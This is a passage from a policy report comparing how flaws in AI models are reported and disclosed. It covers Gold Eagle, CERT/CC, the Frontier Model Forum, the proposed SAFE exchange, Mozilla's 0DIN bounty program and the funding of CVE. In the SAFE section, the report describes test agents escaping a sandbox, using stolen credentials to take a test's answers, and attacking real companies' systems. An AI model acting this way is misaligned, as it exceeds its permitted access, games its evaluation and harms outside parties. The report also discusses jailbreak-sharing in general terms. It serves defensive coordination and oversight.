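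### What a clearinghouse for model flaws could copy

Gold Eagle opened 42 days after Trump's order, while the AI-ISAC had not opened more than 16 months after the Action Plan. Gold Eagle had a deadline, one cabinet secretary in charge and a platform that already worked, which may explain the difference, though two cases can't prove it. A clearinghouse for model flaws could have all three. Since VINCE already accepts jailbreaks, the quickest way to create one would be an order extending Gold Eagle's scope to AI models.

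But high-level support may not last. In November the White House was reorganizing its cybersecurity operations after a change of leadership, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026). A clearinghouse with its own budget and legal basis would be less exposed to these changes. It would also need to settle what legal protection companies have when they report a flaw, which was still uncertain when Gold Eagle opened.

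The bigger obstacle is that AI developers would have a different role. At Gold Eagle, they supply the models that find flaws, mostly in other people's software. This has little downside for them and shows off their products. In a clearinghouse for model flaws, many reports would be about their own products, and the other participants would include their competitors. Anthropic's willingness to join Gold Eagle is therefore weak evidence that it or its rivals would join one for model flaws.

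The technical work would also change. A program can often match two reports of the same software error because they point to the same lines of code, but two jailbreaks can use the same trick in completely different words. Testing whether one defense stops both may be the only way to confirm that the trick is the same. The order also leaves the Commerce Department out of the clearinghouse, although its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the government's specialists in testing models, who would have to be involved from the start.

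Coordinating the search, on the other hand, might work better for models than for software. Moussouris objects that countless people scan open-source code without telling anyone. Far fewer organizations test the leading models intensively, and the models' developers know many of these testers. If the main testers shared their plans, one could try a new kind of jailbreak on all the models while another looked for something else.

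### The six-developer case at Gold Eagle

The university researcher whose jailbreak works on six developers' models should report it through VINCE or FLARE-AI rather than Gold Eagle. Even if an AI tool found the jailbreak, Gold Eagle's software would have to accept a report about a prompt as valid, and nobody has said publicly that it can. At best, the report would reach CERT/CC a little later than if the researcher had sent it there directly.

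Gold Eagle could still delay the case. If it sends CERT/CC hundreds of serious software flaws, analysts may take a long time to reach a jailbreak that the center rates as low in severity. Full test results and a proposed publication date would reduce this risk, because an analyst could quickly see how urgent the case is.

Writing to all six developers on the day the report goes to CERT/CC would also be wise. They would then know about the jailbreak even if the case waited in a queue, and no agency could gain anything by delaying the official warning. The seventh developer would still depend on CERT/CC.

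Gold Eagle would be the right place if the cause turned out to be ordinary software. Suppose the developers had placed an open-source filter in front of their models that was corrupting the text of the request, and five of the six models refused the prompt when the researcher ran it without the filter. The filter's developers could patch the error. Gold Eagle could then help find other products that contain the filter, including the seventh developer's, and distribute the patch. The sixth model, which failed even without the filter, would still need a separate report.

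## Exchanges run by industry: the Frontier Model Forum, SAFE and 0DIN

AI developers can warn one another about flaws without a government clearinghouse. In March 2025, six of the largest signed an agreement to do so through their joint nonprofit, the Frontier Model Forum. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, runs a program called 0DIN that buys reports of flaws in many companies' models and sells the attack data to security teams. The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect confidential reports of AI agents that broke into other people's systems or came close to it.

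### What Forum members may share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), described it to a congressional subcommittee as an industry-supported nonprofit, so the companies that exchange warnings through it presumably also fund it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members may share:

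- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways to poison a model's training data
- Threats, meaning who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how
- Capabilities of concern, meaning things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon

The Forum deliberately keeps the scope narrow, concentrating on threats to national security and public safety, including weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen clearly qualifies, but one that gets it to write insults probably doesn't, even if it works on all six companies' models.

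Members also accept limits on how they use the information they receive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, testing models and training them to close a known gap. A company that learns of a jailbreak of a rival's model can therefore try it on its own model but can't advertise the result. None of the nine uses clearly covers warning customers. A hospital that licenses a member's chatbot benefits if the member improves its filter but may never learn there was a problem.

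The Forum has disclosed little about how its members share warnings. It mentions legal terms that protect trade secrets and respect antitrust law, a secure technical system, and contact between the teams that build defenses at each company. It has not published who must receive a warning, how quickly, or what happens if a member withholds a serious flaw. The online post *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* notes that the full agreement isn't public, which leaves it unclear how anyone would enforce it, "if at all".

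Three of the eight chatbots in CERT/CC's 2025 note on jailbreaks (DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral's) come from companies outside the Forum. Outside researchers can't take part in the Forum's exchange either. They can only report a flaw to a member, which may not share it with the others.

### What has passed between members

No public account appears to name a specific flaw that one member shared with another under the agreement. The closest examples are trial briefings that the Forum described when it announced the agreement, in which it told researchers at other firms about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models. Both companies had chosen to publish this material, so the briefings show that the Forum can reach the right people, but not that members share confidential information with it.

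In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and safety protocols. A repository is much more useful than a single prompt because a developer can run the whole collection against its model and see which kinds still work. Single prompts are also getting easier to replace. According to CNAS (2026), the UK AI Security Institute took only six hours in April to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

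The Forum has also used the shared material to write guidance and build test sets for biology and cybersecurity questions that can have harmless or dangerous purposes. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum credits the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but gives no numbers, examples or test results.

Independent tests suggest that any such improvements are uneven. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Gleave leads, estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak below about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 each broke for under $300. Grok's developer, xAI, is outside the Forum, but Google helped found it. Sixteen months after the agreement, breaking Google's model cost less than a fortieth as much as breaking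 Claude or GPT. The gap shows that access to the same warnings doesn't give members equally good defenses. It doesn't prove that the exchange failed, because Google may have received every warning and decided that stricter filters would block too many harmless requests.

The Forum plans to try sharing with non-member developers, which would close part of the gap. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have named any.

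### How SAFE would work

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sandbox, a sealed environment, during a test of their hacking skills. The models used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take the test's answers from Hugging Face's servers. Ten days later, Anthropic described attacks by three of its models during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. One attack spread to a real security company's systems.

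SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) describes both incidents as the background to SAFE. On July 27, between the two disclosures, the chipmaker Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition building open tools for AI security. It published a draft of SAFE for public comment on August 4. The companies that led the drafting were Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat, one of which was a victim in the incidents.

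Under the draft, a member would have to report an incident if its AI system got into someone else's system without permission, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives most of the timetable, and Cybersecurity Dive adds the 72-hour limit:

1. The member tells affected organizations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible data exposure.
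2. It sends SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
3. It publishes a preliminary account within 30 days, if security, the law and the investigation allow.
4. It reports on its fixes within 90 days.

The draft would also require a company to report an attack by its agent on a real system even if the agent mistook the system for a simulation.

The member would have to keep the evidence, including the prompts, the agent's actions and the credentials it used. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that an agent's harness is its flight recorder. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and can monitor everything it does. Boitano and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as the model for SAFE. But that system mainly collects written accounts from pilots and other staff,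 while crash investigators read the flight recorders. SAFE would need both written accounts and logs, and companies may be slow to hand over logs that contain their customers' data.

SAFE's analysts would look for safeguards that fail repeatedly and would publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings. For agents that accidentally reach real systems, THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) lists possible recommendations such as blocking internet access by default and automatically stopping the agent when nobody is sure what it may do. Reviews would also cover whether a cloud or testing partner had undermined a safeguard the developer relied on.

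The Linux Foundation says no single vendor or part of the industry should control the findings, and government agencies could take part only as observers. The principle is sensible, but a company that supplied most of the analysts could still influence their conclusions.

### Who has joined, and where SAFE stands

On September 2, Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects. According to Techzine, the move is meant to keep a single vendor from steering the alliance. Nvidia still contributes tools, including garak, the scanner used for most of AVID's reports.

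By August the alliance had more than 120 members, including Microsoft, Amazon, Hugging Face and Mistral. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* lists SpaceX, which owns xAI, among the founders. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make some of the most capable models, and agents from two of them caused the July incidents. Neither of those two companies would have to report another incident to SAFE, although both disclosed the July incidents without any exchange requiring it.

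New management may not be enough to persuade them to join. On its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, the Open Secure AI Alliance calls open models and weights "foundational to secure AI". The Stack reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed out of the alliance because he feared that people would turn open-weight models into weapons, and that he wanted mandatory safety tests for all models. If SAFE were separate from the alliance, companies that disagree with the alliance about open weights could still use SAFE to learn from other companies' accidents.

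Together, the Forum and the alliance include at least seven of the eight companies whose chatbots appear in CERT/CC's 2025 note. However, the two appear to have no formal link. Microsoft and Amazon belong to both, but the Forum's limits on how members use information may prevent them from passing warnings between the two.

In September the alliance's website still listed SAFE as a request for comments. As of early December, nobody appears to have announced an opening date, staff or a first report.

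### The argument for reporting near misses

SAFE would require reports of certain near misses as well as actual incidents. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as an agent's failed attempt to log in to another company's server. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who expects near-miss reports to be SAFE's most valuable material. A successful break-in makes the news, but a failed attempt usually stays in one company's logs, so others running similar agents never hear about it.

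Near misses are also more common than disasters, so a pattern can emerge before anyone gets hurt. Unlike disasters, they show which safeguard worked. A company that reports a near miss should also be more candid, because no one was harmed.

The main difficulty is the number of reports. Uber monitors more than 200,000 agent sessions a day, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. If an agent tried something forbidden in one session out of 10,000, a rate chosen only for illustration, Uber alone would have about 20 near misses a day, or 7,300 a year. SAFE would need a stricter test, such as asking only for cases in which an agent got past one safeguard before another stopped it. Even then, the companies that monitor their agents best would report the most near misses, so the totals would not show which companies are least safe.

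The Forum agrees that near misses deserve attention but thinks voluntary channels suit them better than legal duties, since broad duties can bury important signals and discourage early warnings. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries, treats the level of harm and the means of enforcement as separate design choices. SAFE's draft is a compromise that would require members to report some near misses but keep membership voluntary.

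### How 0DIN buys and discloses a flaw

Few developers pay for jailbreaks. Gleave finds that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier model developers that offer a concrete way to report them. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty but buys some through private campaigns on particular kinds of harm. 0DIN, short for 0Day Investigative Network, pays for jailbreaks of any widely used model, whether or not the model's developer pays for them. Mozilla justified the program in *Keeping GenAI technologies secure is a shared responsibility* by arguing that securing generative AI is too complex for one organization.

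The terms that 0DIN updated in October 2026 set out the procedure:

1. The researcher sends a short summary and a list of affected models. Within three business days, 0DIN replies with a decision on scope and a likely price.
2. If the researcher sends the full details, 0DIN tries to validate them within two weeks.
3. The two sides sign a contract, and 0DIN pays within 30 days.
4. 0DIN looks for a public contact at the affected vendor and sends an overview. The vendor can then ask for the full report.
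5. 0DIN publishes the flaw after it decides that the conditions for disclosure are met.

At 0DIN, jailbreaks start at low to high severity, with maximum bounties of $500 to $5,000 depending on the severity. The top bounty of $15,000 is for severe flaws, such as a way to copy a closed model. If two people report the same flaw of medium or higher severity within a week, they share the bounty. Researchers can stay anonymous in the published advisory, but they must give 0DIN government identification to be paid.

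0DIN gives vendors of applications built on AI models up to 120 days before it publishes a flaw. It sets no deadline for flaws in the models themselves, and waits until it judges that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. A slow developer can therefore delay the public warning for everyone, whereas CERT/CC publishes after 45 days even without a fix. The researcher must also not disclose the flaw until 0DIN publishes it.

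A report in AVID (2026), AVID-2026-R0067, describes a jailbreak, scored by 0DIN's methods, that works on models from at least six developers: DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The report is dated February 2026, but the OpenAI models it lists all predate GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Since 0DIN accepts only flaws that affect the latest generation of models, the jailbreak probably stayed private for six months or more.

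### What 0DIN sells

On its website, 0DIN sells a scanner that runs known attacks against a customer's AI systems, a feed of attacks for teams with their own scanner, and software that detects attacks as they arrive. It advertises more than 3,500 researchers and more than 20,000 human-checked probes. New attacks automatically appear in a customer's next scan. Nothing in the published terms requires 0DIN to wait for the developer's response before giving customers an attack, so a bank could receive a working jailbreak months before the public hears of it. The bank can then protect itself, but each new customer is another place from which the jailbreak could leak.

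0DIN makes some of its material available for free. Mozilla released a free version of the scanner with 179 probes from the wider community, but only six from the bounty program. An index by 0DIN lists 31 public disclosures, 29 of which affect multiple models. Bounty hunters thus keep finding jailbreaks that transfer between models, though they also have good reason to look for them, since a flaw in several popular models is easier to sell.

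Much of 0DIN's work is validating reports. Its *Bug Bounty* page ranks contributors by a "quality ratio", apparently the share of their submissions that 0DIN accepts. The top contributor has a ratio of 75%, and the next four have between 55% and 58%. If 0DIN rejects more than two in five reports from most of its leading researchers, developers who receive unfiltered reports presumably have to reject a much larger share. 0DIN does not appear to publish how much it has paid out, how many vendors asked for a full report or how many fixed the flaw.

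### What each arrangement rewards

| | Frontier Model Forum | SAFE, as proposed | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Six member companies | Members, who may include outside researchers | Eligible researchers, for payment |
| Who hears first | Other members | Affected organizations and SAFE | 0DIN, then vendors and customers |
| When the public hears | No published rule | Within 30 days, where appropriate | When 0DIN judges a model flaw mitigated |
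| Public record | General statements | None yet | 31 disclosures in its index |

Companies share information most readily when a problem harms all of them and reporting it doesn't make any of them look careless. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, were using it to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to train models on their models' answers. This copying harms all three, and they can report it without admitting that their safety training failed.

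A company that reports a jailbreak, unlike one that reports an attacker, reveals a weakness in its own product. The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues suggested that the developer with the strongest defenses would give better information than it received, so that developer also has the least to gain from sharing. An exchange that relies on goodwill will probably receive many reports about attackers who threaten all its members and fewer about flaws that embarrass one of them.

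0DIN avoids this problem because its researchers don't work for the companies whose models they break. But it has a different conflict of interest. 0DIN decides when to publish a model flaw, and it earns more from flaws that stay private, since customers have less reason to pay for an attack that anyone can read about. This doesn't mean that it delays disclosure on purpose. It also has reasons to publish, because published flaws advertise the program and Mozilla has a reputation for openness to protect. Still, a fixed deadline for publishing model flaws would remove the temptation to delay.

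Defenders of closed exchanges reply that companies share information only because outsiders can't see it. The Forum argues that sharing quickly loses its value if members fear punishment, lawsuits or lost business, and that they will share less if taking part triggers a duty to report to regulators. This argument is convincing for the details of an unfixed jailbreak. SAFE offers no legal protection to companies that report, yet Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". That is encouraging, but submitting the first damaging report is harder than supporting a draft.

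But the Forum, like MITRE and Gold Eagle, could publish totals without breaking confidentiality. The most useful figures would be how many flaws members exchanged in a year, how many of those flaws also affected a second company's model, and how long the fixes took. These would be the first real evidence of whether the exchange works.

### The six-developer case in the three exchanges

The university researcher whose jailbreak works on six developers' models can't report it to the Forum directly. If four of the six are members, the researcher could tell one of them and ask it to warn the other three, which might then hear within days. The seventh developer, whose model nobody has tested, might also hear if it belongs to the Forum. But the first company has no known duty to pass the jailbreak on, the researcher may never learn whether it did, and the two nonmembers would hear nothing through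 the Forum. The Forum is a useful extra channel as long as the researcher avoids any bounty contract that forbids telling others.

SAFE isn't open yet, so it couldn't take the case. Even if it were, a jailbreak found in a laboratory would not count as an incident, because no AI system has broken into anything. SAFE would become relevant if someone used the jailbreak to make a company's agent attack another company's servers. It could then help businesses that run the open-weight model, since limits on what an agent can reach still work after the model's own defenses fail.

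0DIN would probably want the jailbreak and might pay up to $5,000, a significant sum for a student. It would try to contact the developers, and its customers would find out in their next scan whether the attack worked on the models they use. A customer that used the seventh developer's model could then report the problem. However, the researcher would lose control over when to disclose the flaw. Copies of the open-weight model will stay vulnerable, so 0DIN would have to decide whether the flaw still affects mainstream models, and the researcher would have to keep quiet until 0DIN had decided.

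0DIN buys only flaws that nobody has reported before, so going to CERT/CC first would probably forfeit the bounty. But selling the flaw to 0DIN could prevent the researcher from going to CERT/CC at all. Before revealing the details, the researcher should therefore send 0DIN only the short summary and ask it to agree in writing to a fixed publication date and to CERT/CC's involvement. If 0DIN refuses either term, the researcher should give up the bounty and file the report with CERT/CC.

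## Who pays, who controls and who is legally protected

When 0DIN buys a jailbreak, it also buys the right to decide when to make it public. Most other bodies keep payment and control more separate, but all of them need funding, and they need competing companies to trust them with information about their own weaknesses. They also depend on laws that let people report a flaw without risking a lawsuit.

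### Four ways to pay

| Source of money | Examples | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Government contract | CERT/CC, the CVE list | One sponsor can end the program at short notice |
| Member dues | Most ISACs | Those who can't pay lose the service |
| Philanthropy and volunteers | AVID | Work stops when a grant runs out or people get busy |
| Vendor sponsorship | The Open Secure AI Alliance | Sponsors influence what the body looks for |

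0DIN fits none of these rows because it sells its attack data to customers.

AI has so few large developers that a coordination center funded by their dues would depend heavily on each one, although dues look safer than a government contract. Suppose a center cost $10 million a year and 12 developers split the bill equally, at about $833,000 each. If three left after the center published something they disliked, it would lose a quarter of its income, or the other nine would have to pay about $1.1 million each. An ISAC with hundreds of banks would lose little of its income if three left. An AI center funded by developers' dues would therefore have to consider the risk to its budget every time it published.

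Vendor sponsorship has a more severe form of the same weakness, since one company may supply most of the money or tools. AVID has avoided this dependence, but as a result it cataloged nothing for a year.

### The near-lapse of the CVE contract

On April 15, 2025, MITRE's vice president Yosry Barsoum warned the board of the CVE program that the government contract for running its list of software flaws would expire the next day. The website would stay up, but MITRE would add no new entries, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) paid for the program through CISA and had awarded about $40 million the year before. Matt Tait, an executive at the security company Corellium, expected the list to go out of date quickly. Companies would then have to watch many other sources for news of flaws, and some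 would leave vulnerable software running for longer.

Late that night, CISA extended the contract for 11 months. It made this public the next day, a few hours after some board members had announced a new nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to take over the program. Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) quotes the foundation as saying that dependence on "a single government sponsor" had long raised doubts about the list's sustainability and neutrality. People close to the program told KrebsOnSecurity that its budget had also been uncertain until the last minute on earlier occasions.

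Others kept preparing for the next crisis despite the extension. The Stack's *CVE Board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* reported that Luxembourg's computer incident response center had launched a decentralized numbering scheme. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has since introduced its own system. These backups make a shutdown less dangerous, but they also weaken the main benefit of CVE. If a European list and an American list give the same flaw different numbers, someone has to keep track of which entries match.

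In 2025, CISA argued that the CVE program should stay with the government because private organizations have conflicts of interest and put "shareholder value over national security". That is a fair objection to control by software vendors, but a weaker one to control by a nonprofit with many funders. Kent Landfield, a founding board member of CVE and an officer of the foundation, told Inside Cybersecurity that other organizations had already asked how they could contribute money. CISA also became more open to outside funding. In September 2025, its cyber chief, Nick Andersen, said that new funding opportunities would mostly come from international partners, as Beard (2025) reported in *CISA looks to include international partnerships, governance changes to maintain CVE program*.

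The CVE program's funding is now more secure. According to CVE Board minutes (2026), members heard in January 2026 that the program would face no "funding cliff" when the extension ran out in March. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CVE used to compete for leftover money in CISA's budget and now apparently has a protected place in it.

Control has changed much less. The board has 24 members but mostly gives advice, while MITRE makes the final decisions. One board member has repeatedly asked to see MITRE's contract with CISA, which The Record values at $57.8 million, but MITRE has refused, citing legal protections. Without seeing the contract, board members can't check what MITRE has promised to deliver or whether it has delivered it. A center for AI flaws could avoid this by publishing its contract from the start, with sensitive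 technical details removed.

CERT/CC depends on some of the same federal money, so its work on jailbreaks could face a similar funding crisis. A lapse there might do more immediate damage, because old CVE entries stay readable when funding stops, but an embargo needs someone to answer messages and keep six developers to the same disclosure date.

### Plans to rebuild the public record

*CVE at a Crossroads*, published in October 2025 by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, is the most ambitious proposal for CVE. It calls for a Global Vulnerability Catalog that would start from CVE and be governed jointly by governments, companies and civil society. As CyberScoop describes it, the catalog would have a wider choice of board members and several kinds of funding. The varied funding would protect it from the loss of any one sponsor. The transition would be hard because the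 plan relies on the US government to lead the creation of a body it would no longer control.

CISA's own plan, set out in a white paper of September 2026, would not move the CVE program, but proposes better governance, wider participation, stronger data systems and more reliable entries. The need is clear from the figures in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026). The program had published more than 67,000 entries in 2026 by mid-September, or about 260 a day, and submissions to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025.

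Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on software identifiers, told Starks that CISA's paper doesn't address the biggest problem, which is that a growing share of entries lack an identifier that lets a program recognize the affected product. CERT/CC's 2025 note on jailbreaks had the same fault, since its machine-readable file marked no product as affected. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck added that CISA could already measure many of its proposed signs of success but doesn't publish the results.

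The NVD has struggled more than CVE. ITIF's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department's inspector general found significant failures in how the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) operates and governs the database. The inspector general had examined NIST's plan for reducing its backlog of unprocessed flaws. NIST now adds detail to only some entries.

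In August NIST asked the public how to modernize the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) reports that one question was whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are adequate for AI. They are not adequate for jailbreaks, because hosted models can change without a new version number and the industry has no agreed severity scale. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026) argues that the redesign should include vulnerability disclosure, and *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, calls for structural changes to the whole CVE system.

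Congress may also give CVE a legal basis. That would make the program harder to cancel, but officials warned in August that detailed rules could stop it from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). The warning applies even more to AI flaws, because their definition is still disputed. A law could guarantee funding and the staff's independence while letting the staff define the technical categories.

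### What happened to the Multi-State ISAC

The Multi-State ISAC helps state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the United States defend their networks. It belongs to the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, and for years federal money let thousands of public bodies join for free. In March 2025, CISA cut about $10 million a year from the nonprofit's funding. This ended federal support for a sister center on elections and for part of the Multi-State ISAC's work. For several months, the nonprofit itself paid for the missing services. The remaining federal agreement ended on September 30, 2025, and the ISAC began charging its members.

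The ISAC survived without the last-minute rescue that CVE received because its parent had other income, including sales of security products, and many members had a reason to pay. Fees still exclude some of the places that most need help. A large state can afford them, but a small town with no security staff may not know what help it is missing until an attack succeeds.

The Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI in September. State and local bodies of different sizes will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses in their systems, check which are real and decide what to fix first. The partners will then publish guidance for others. OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, said the partnership was meant to reach smaller teams with few resources. Fees are most likely to exclude these same teams. In the announcement, the center doesn't state whether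 OpenAI is also giving it money.

The pilot concerns flaws in government networks, so OpenAI's interests mostly match the members' interests. They would match less if the center also handled flaws in AI models. If a town reported a jailbreak of ChatGPT while the center relied on OpenAI for tools and training, the center's staff might still warn everyone immediately, but members would have reason to doubt that they would. A written rule that sponsors have no say over warnings about their own products would help, and it would be easier to agree on before the first such report.

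### Four tests of neutrality

An organization's neutrality is better judged by its practices than by its own claims. The table therefore compares a state body, a membership organization and a university center on who may report a flaw, who hears about it first, who can suppress publication, and whether rivals and foreign developers get the same service.

| Test | Gold Eagle | Frontier Model Forum | CERT/CC |
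|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Anyone | Six member companies | Anyone |
| Who hears first | Staff from government and industry | Other members | Affected vendors, and possibly US sponsors |
| Who can suppress publication | No published rule | The members | Nobody, because the reporter may publish |
| Equal service | Unknown | Members only | Largely, though some vendors got less notice in 2025 |

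The right to publish probably matters most, because it limits the damage from failing the other tests. If a center tells a favored company about a flaw three weeks early, that company's rivals are worse off for three weeks. If someone can also suppress the report, the rivals may never learn of the flaw. CERT/CC does best on this test because reporters keep the right to publish elsewhere, regardless of how its staff behave.

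The Forum's low score isn't a reason to close it, because its members never promised to serve everyone and may exchange material that they would not give a public body. But treating it as the industry's coordinator would be a mistake, since it has no obligations to Mistral, xAI or DeepSeek.

Gold Eagle accepts reports from anyone, but it has no public list of participants or public rules on delays, so outsiders cannot judge it on the other three tests.

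The evidence on whether CERT/CC treats rival AI developers equally is mixed but mostly favorable. In the 2025 jailbreak case, the foreign developers DeepSeek and Mistral got as much notice as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though X got much less. That looks more like disorganization than favoritism. The influence of CERT/CC's sponsors is a greater concern. If staff know that the government paying for their center could decline to renew their contract, they might withhold a note without being told to. There is no public sign that this has influenced a decision about AI, but outsiders could not easily detect it.

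A university without a government sponsor would avoid that problem but have less money. FLARE-AI, whose designers include academics, is close to this model. It is neutral partly because it leaves almost every decision to the reporter and the recipients. A center that validates flaws and sets disclosure dates would face much more pressure.

### Whether Europe and China would trust an American center

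The CVE funding scare made many governments and companies outside the United States notice how much they relied on the US government. *The CVE Funding Crisis* (2025), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, describes global dependence on a single registry as a danger. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, strongly supports CVE but points out in *Strengthening the CVE Program* how heavily the program relies on US money and oversight.

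European doubts go beyond funding. A source close to CVE told CSO Online that some Europeans "don't want to point their technical data directly at a US-funded government thing". There have reportedly been discussions about changing the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to refer to an ENISA identifier instead of CVE. Since September 2026, that law has required makers of software products to warn European authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability. It is less clear how the rule applies to a hosted chatbot. If it does, a European developer would have to report to a European body but could choose whether to report to an American one.

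China's rules are a greater obstacle. Since September 2021, makers of network products in China have had to report vulnerabilities to the government within two days. The rules also forbid giving unpublished details to any foreign organization except the maker of the affected product. An engineer at Alibaba's cloud company reported Log4Shell, a flaw that alarmed the software industry in December 2021, to the American foundation that maintains the affected software. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not told the ministry promptly.

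It is uncertain whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under these rules. If it does, a researcher in China could report one to OpenAI but not to CERT/CC. A Chinese developer that got a warning from CERT/CC might also have to pass it to its own government within two days, before a 45-day embargo ended. CERT/CC may show an unfixed flaw to its American sponsors, so the other developers in the case have to assume that both governments may find out about it.

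Foreign developers need much less trust to receive a warning than to send one. DeepSeek lost nothing by reading CERT/CC's message in 2025, and it replied publicly when the American companies did not. It would need much more trust to tell an American center about a weakness in its own unreleased model. A US-based center can therefore protect users of foreign models reasonably well, but it should expect most reports on those models to come from people outside the companies that develop them.

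Regional coordinators could do more. For example, a European developer might report to a European center, which would exchange cases with CERT/CC under rules both agreed to. Software coordinators already cooperate across borders, and Vultron gives them a common way to describe an embargo. But VINCE allows only one coordinator per case, and a second center would need people who can test AI models. Paying for two such teams may be worthwhile if companies would otherwise send no reports.

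### What the 2015 information sharing law protects

The main US law in this area is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called CISA 2015, though it has no special connection to the agency CISA. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with the government or each other. Cyber threat indicators are information that describes a threat or vulnerability, and defensive measures are ways of dealing with one.

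The law gives them several protections:

- Liability: nobody can sue a company for sharing an indicator in the way the law prescribes.
- Antitrust: competitors may exchange indicators and help each other to stop a threat without breaking antitrust law.
- Confidentiality: shared information keeps its status as a trade secret, and people can't obtain it through freedom of information requests.
- Regulation: agencies generally may not use what a company shares to punish its lawful activities.

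To qualify for these protections, a company has to remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. For reports to the government, liability protection also generally requires using the process run by DHS, so a developer that phoned the White House task force about a dangerous jailbreak might not qualify. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies to have lawyers check whether the law fully covers their work with Gold Eagle, and suggests contracts as a possible substitute. A contract can require participants to keep information secret, but it can't prevent lawsuits from outsiders.

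Congress wrote the law to last ten years, and it expired on September 30, 2025. It stayed expired for about six weeks, until a government shutdown ended, and lapsed again for a few days around the start of February 2026. In September 2026, another temporary funding bill extended it to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

Few people in Congress oppose the information-sharing law. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it, refuses to support a long extension without an amendment to stop the government from pressuring social media companies over speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). On November 1, 35 business groups asked Congress to include a ten-year extension in the annual defense bill. Only the House version has one, according to *Business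 groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office also want a long-term renewal. As of December 5, Congress does not appear to have extended the law past December 11.

Information shared while the law is in force stays protected after the law expires, but information shared after that is not protected. Suppose CERT/CC opened a case on December 1 with a 45-day embargo ending on January 15. Unless the law is extended beyond December 11, the vendors' first messages would be protected, but any discussion of fixes after that date would not.

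The lapses have done less harm than critics feared. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from sharing. That would affect AI more than banking, where companies have exchanged warnings since 1999 and already know their contacts and lawyers.

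### Whether the law covers a jailbreak

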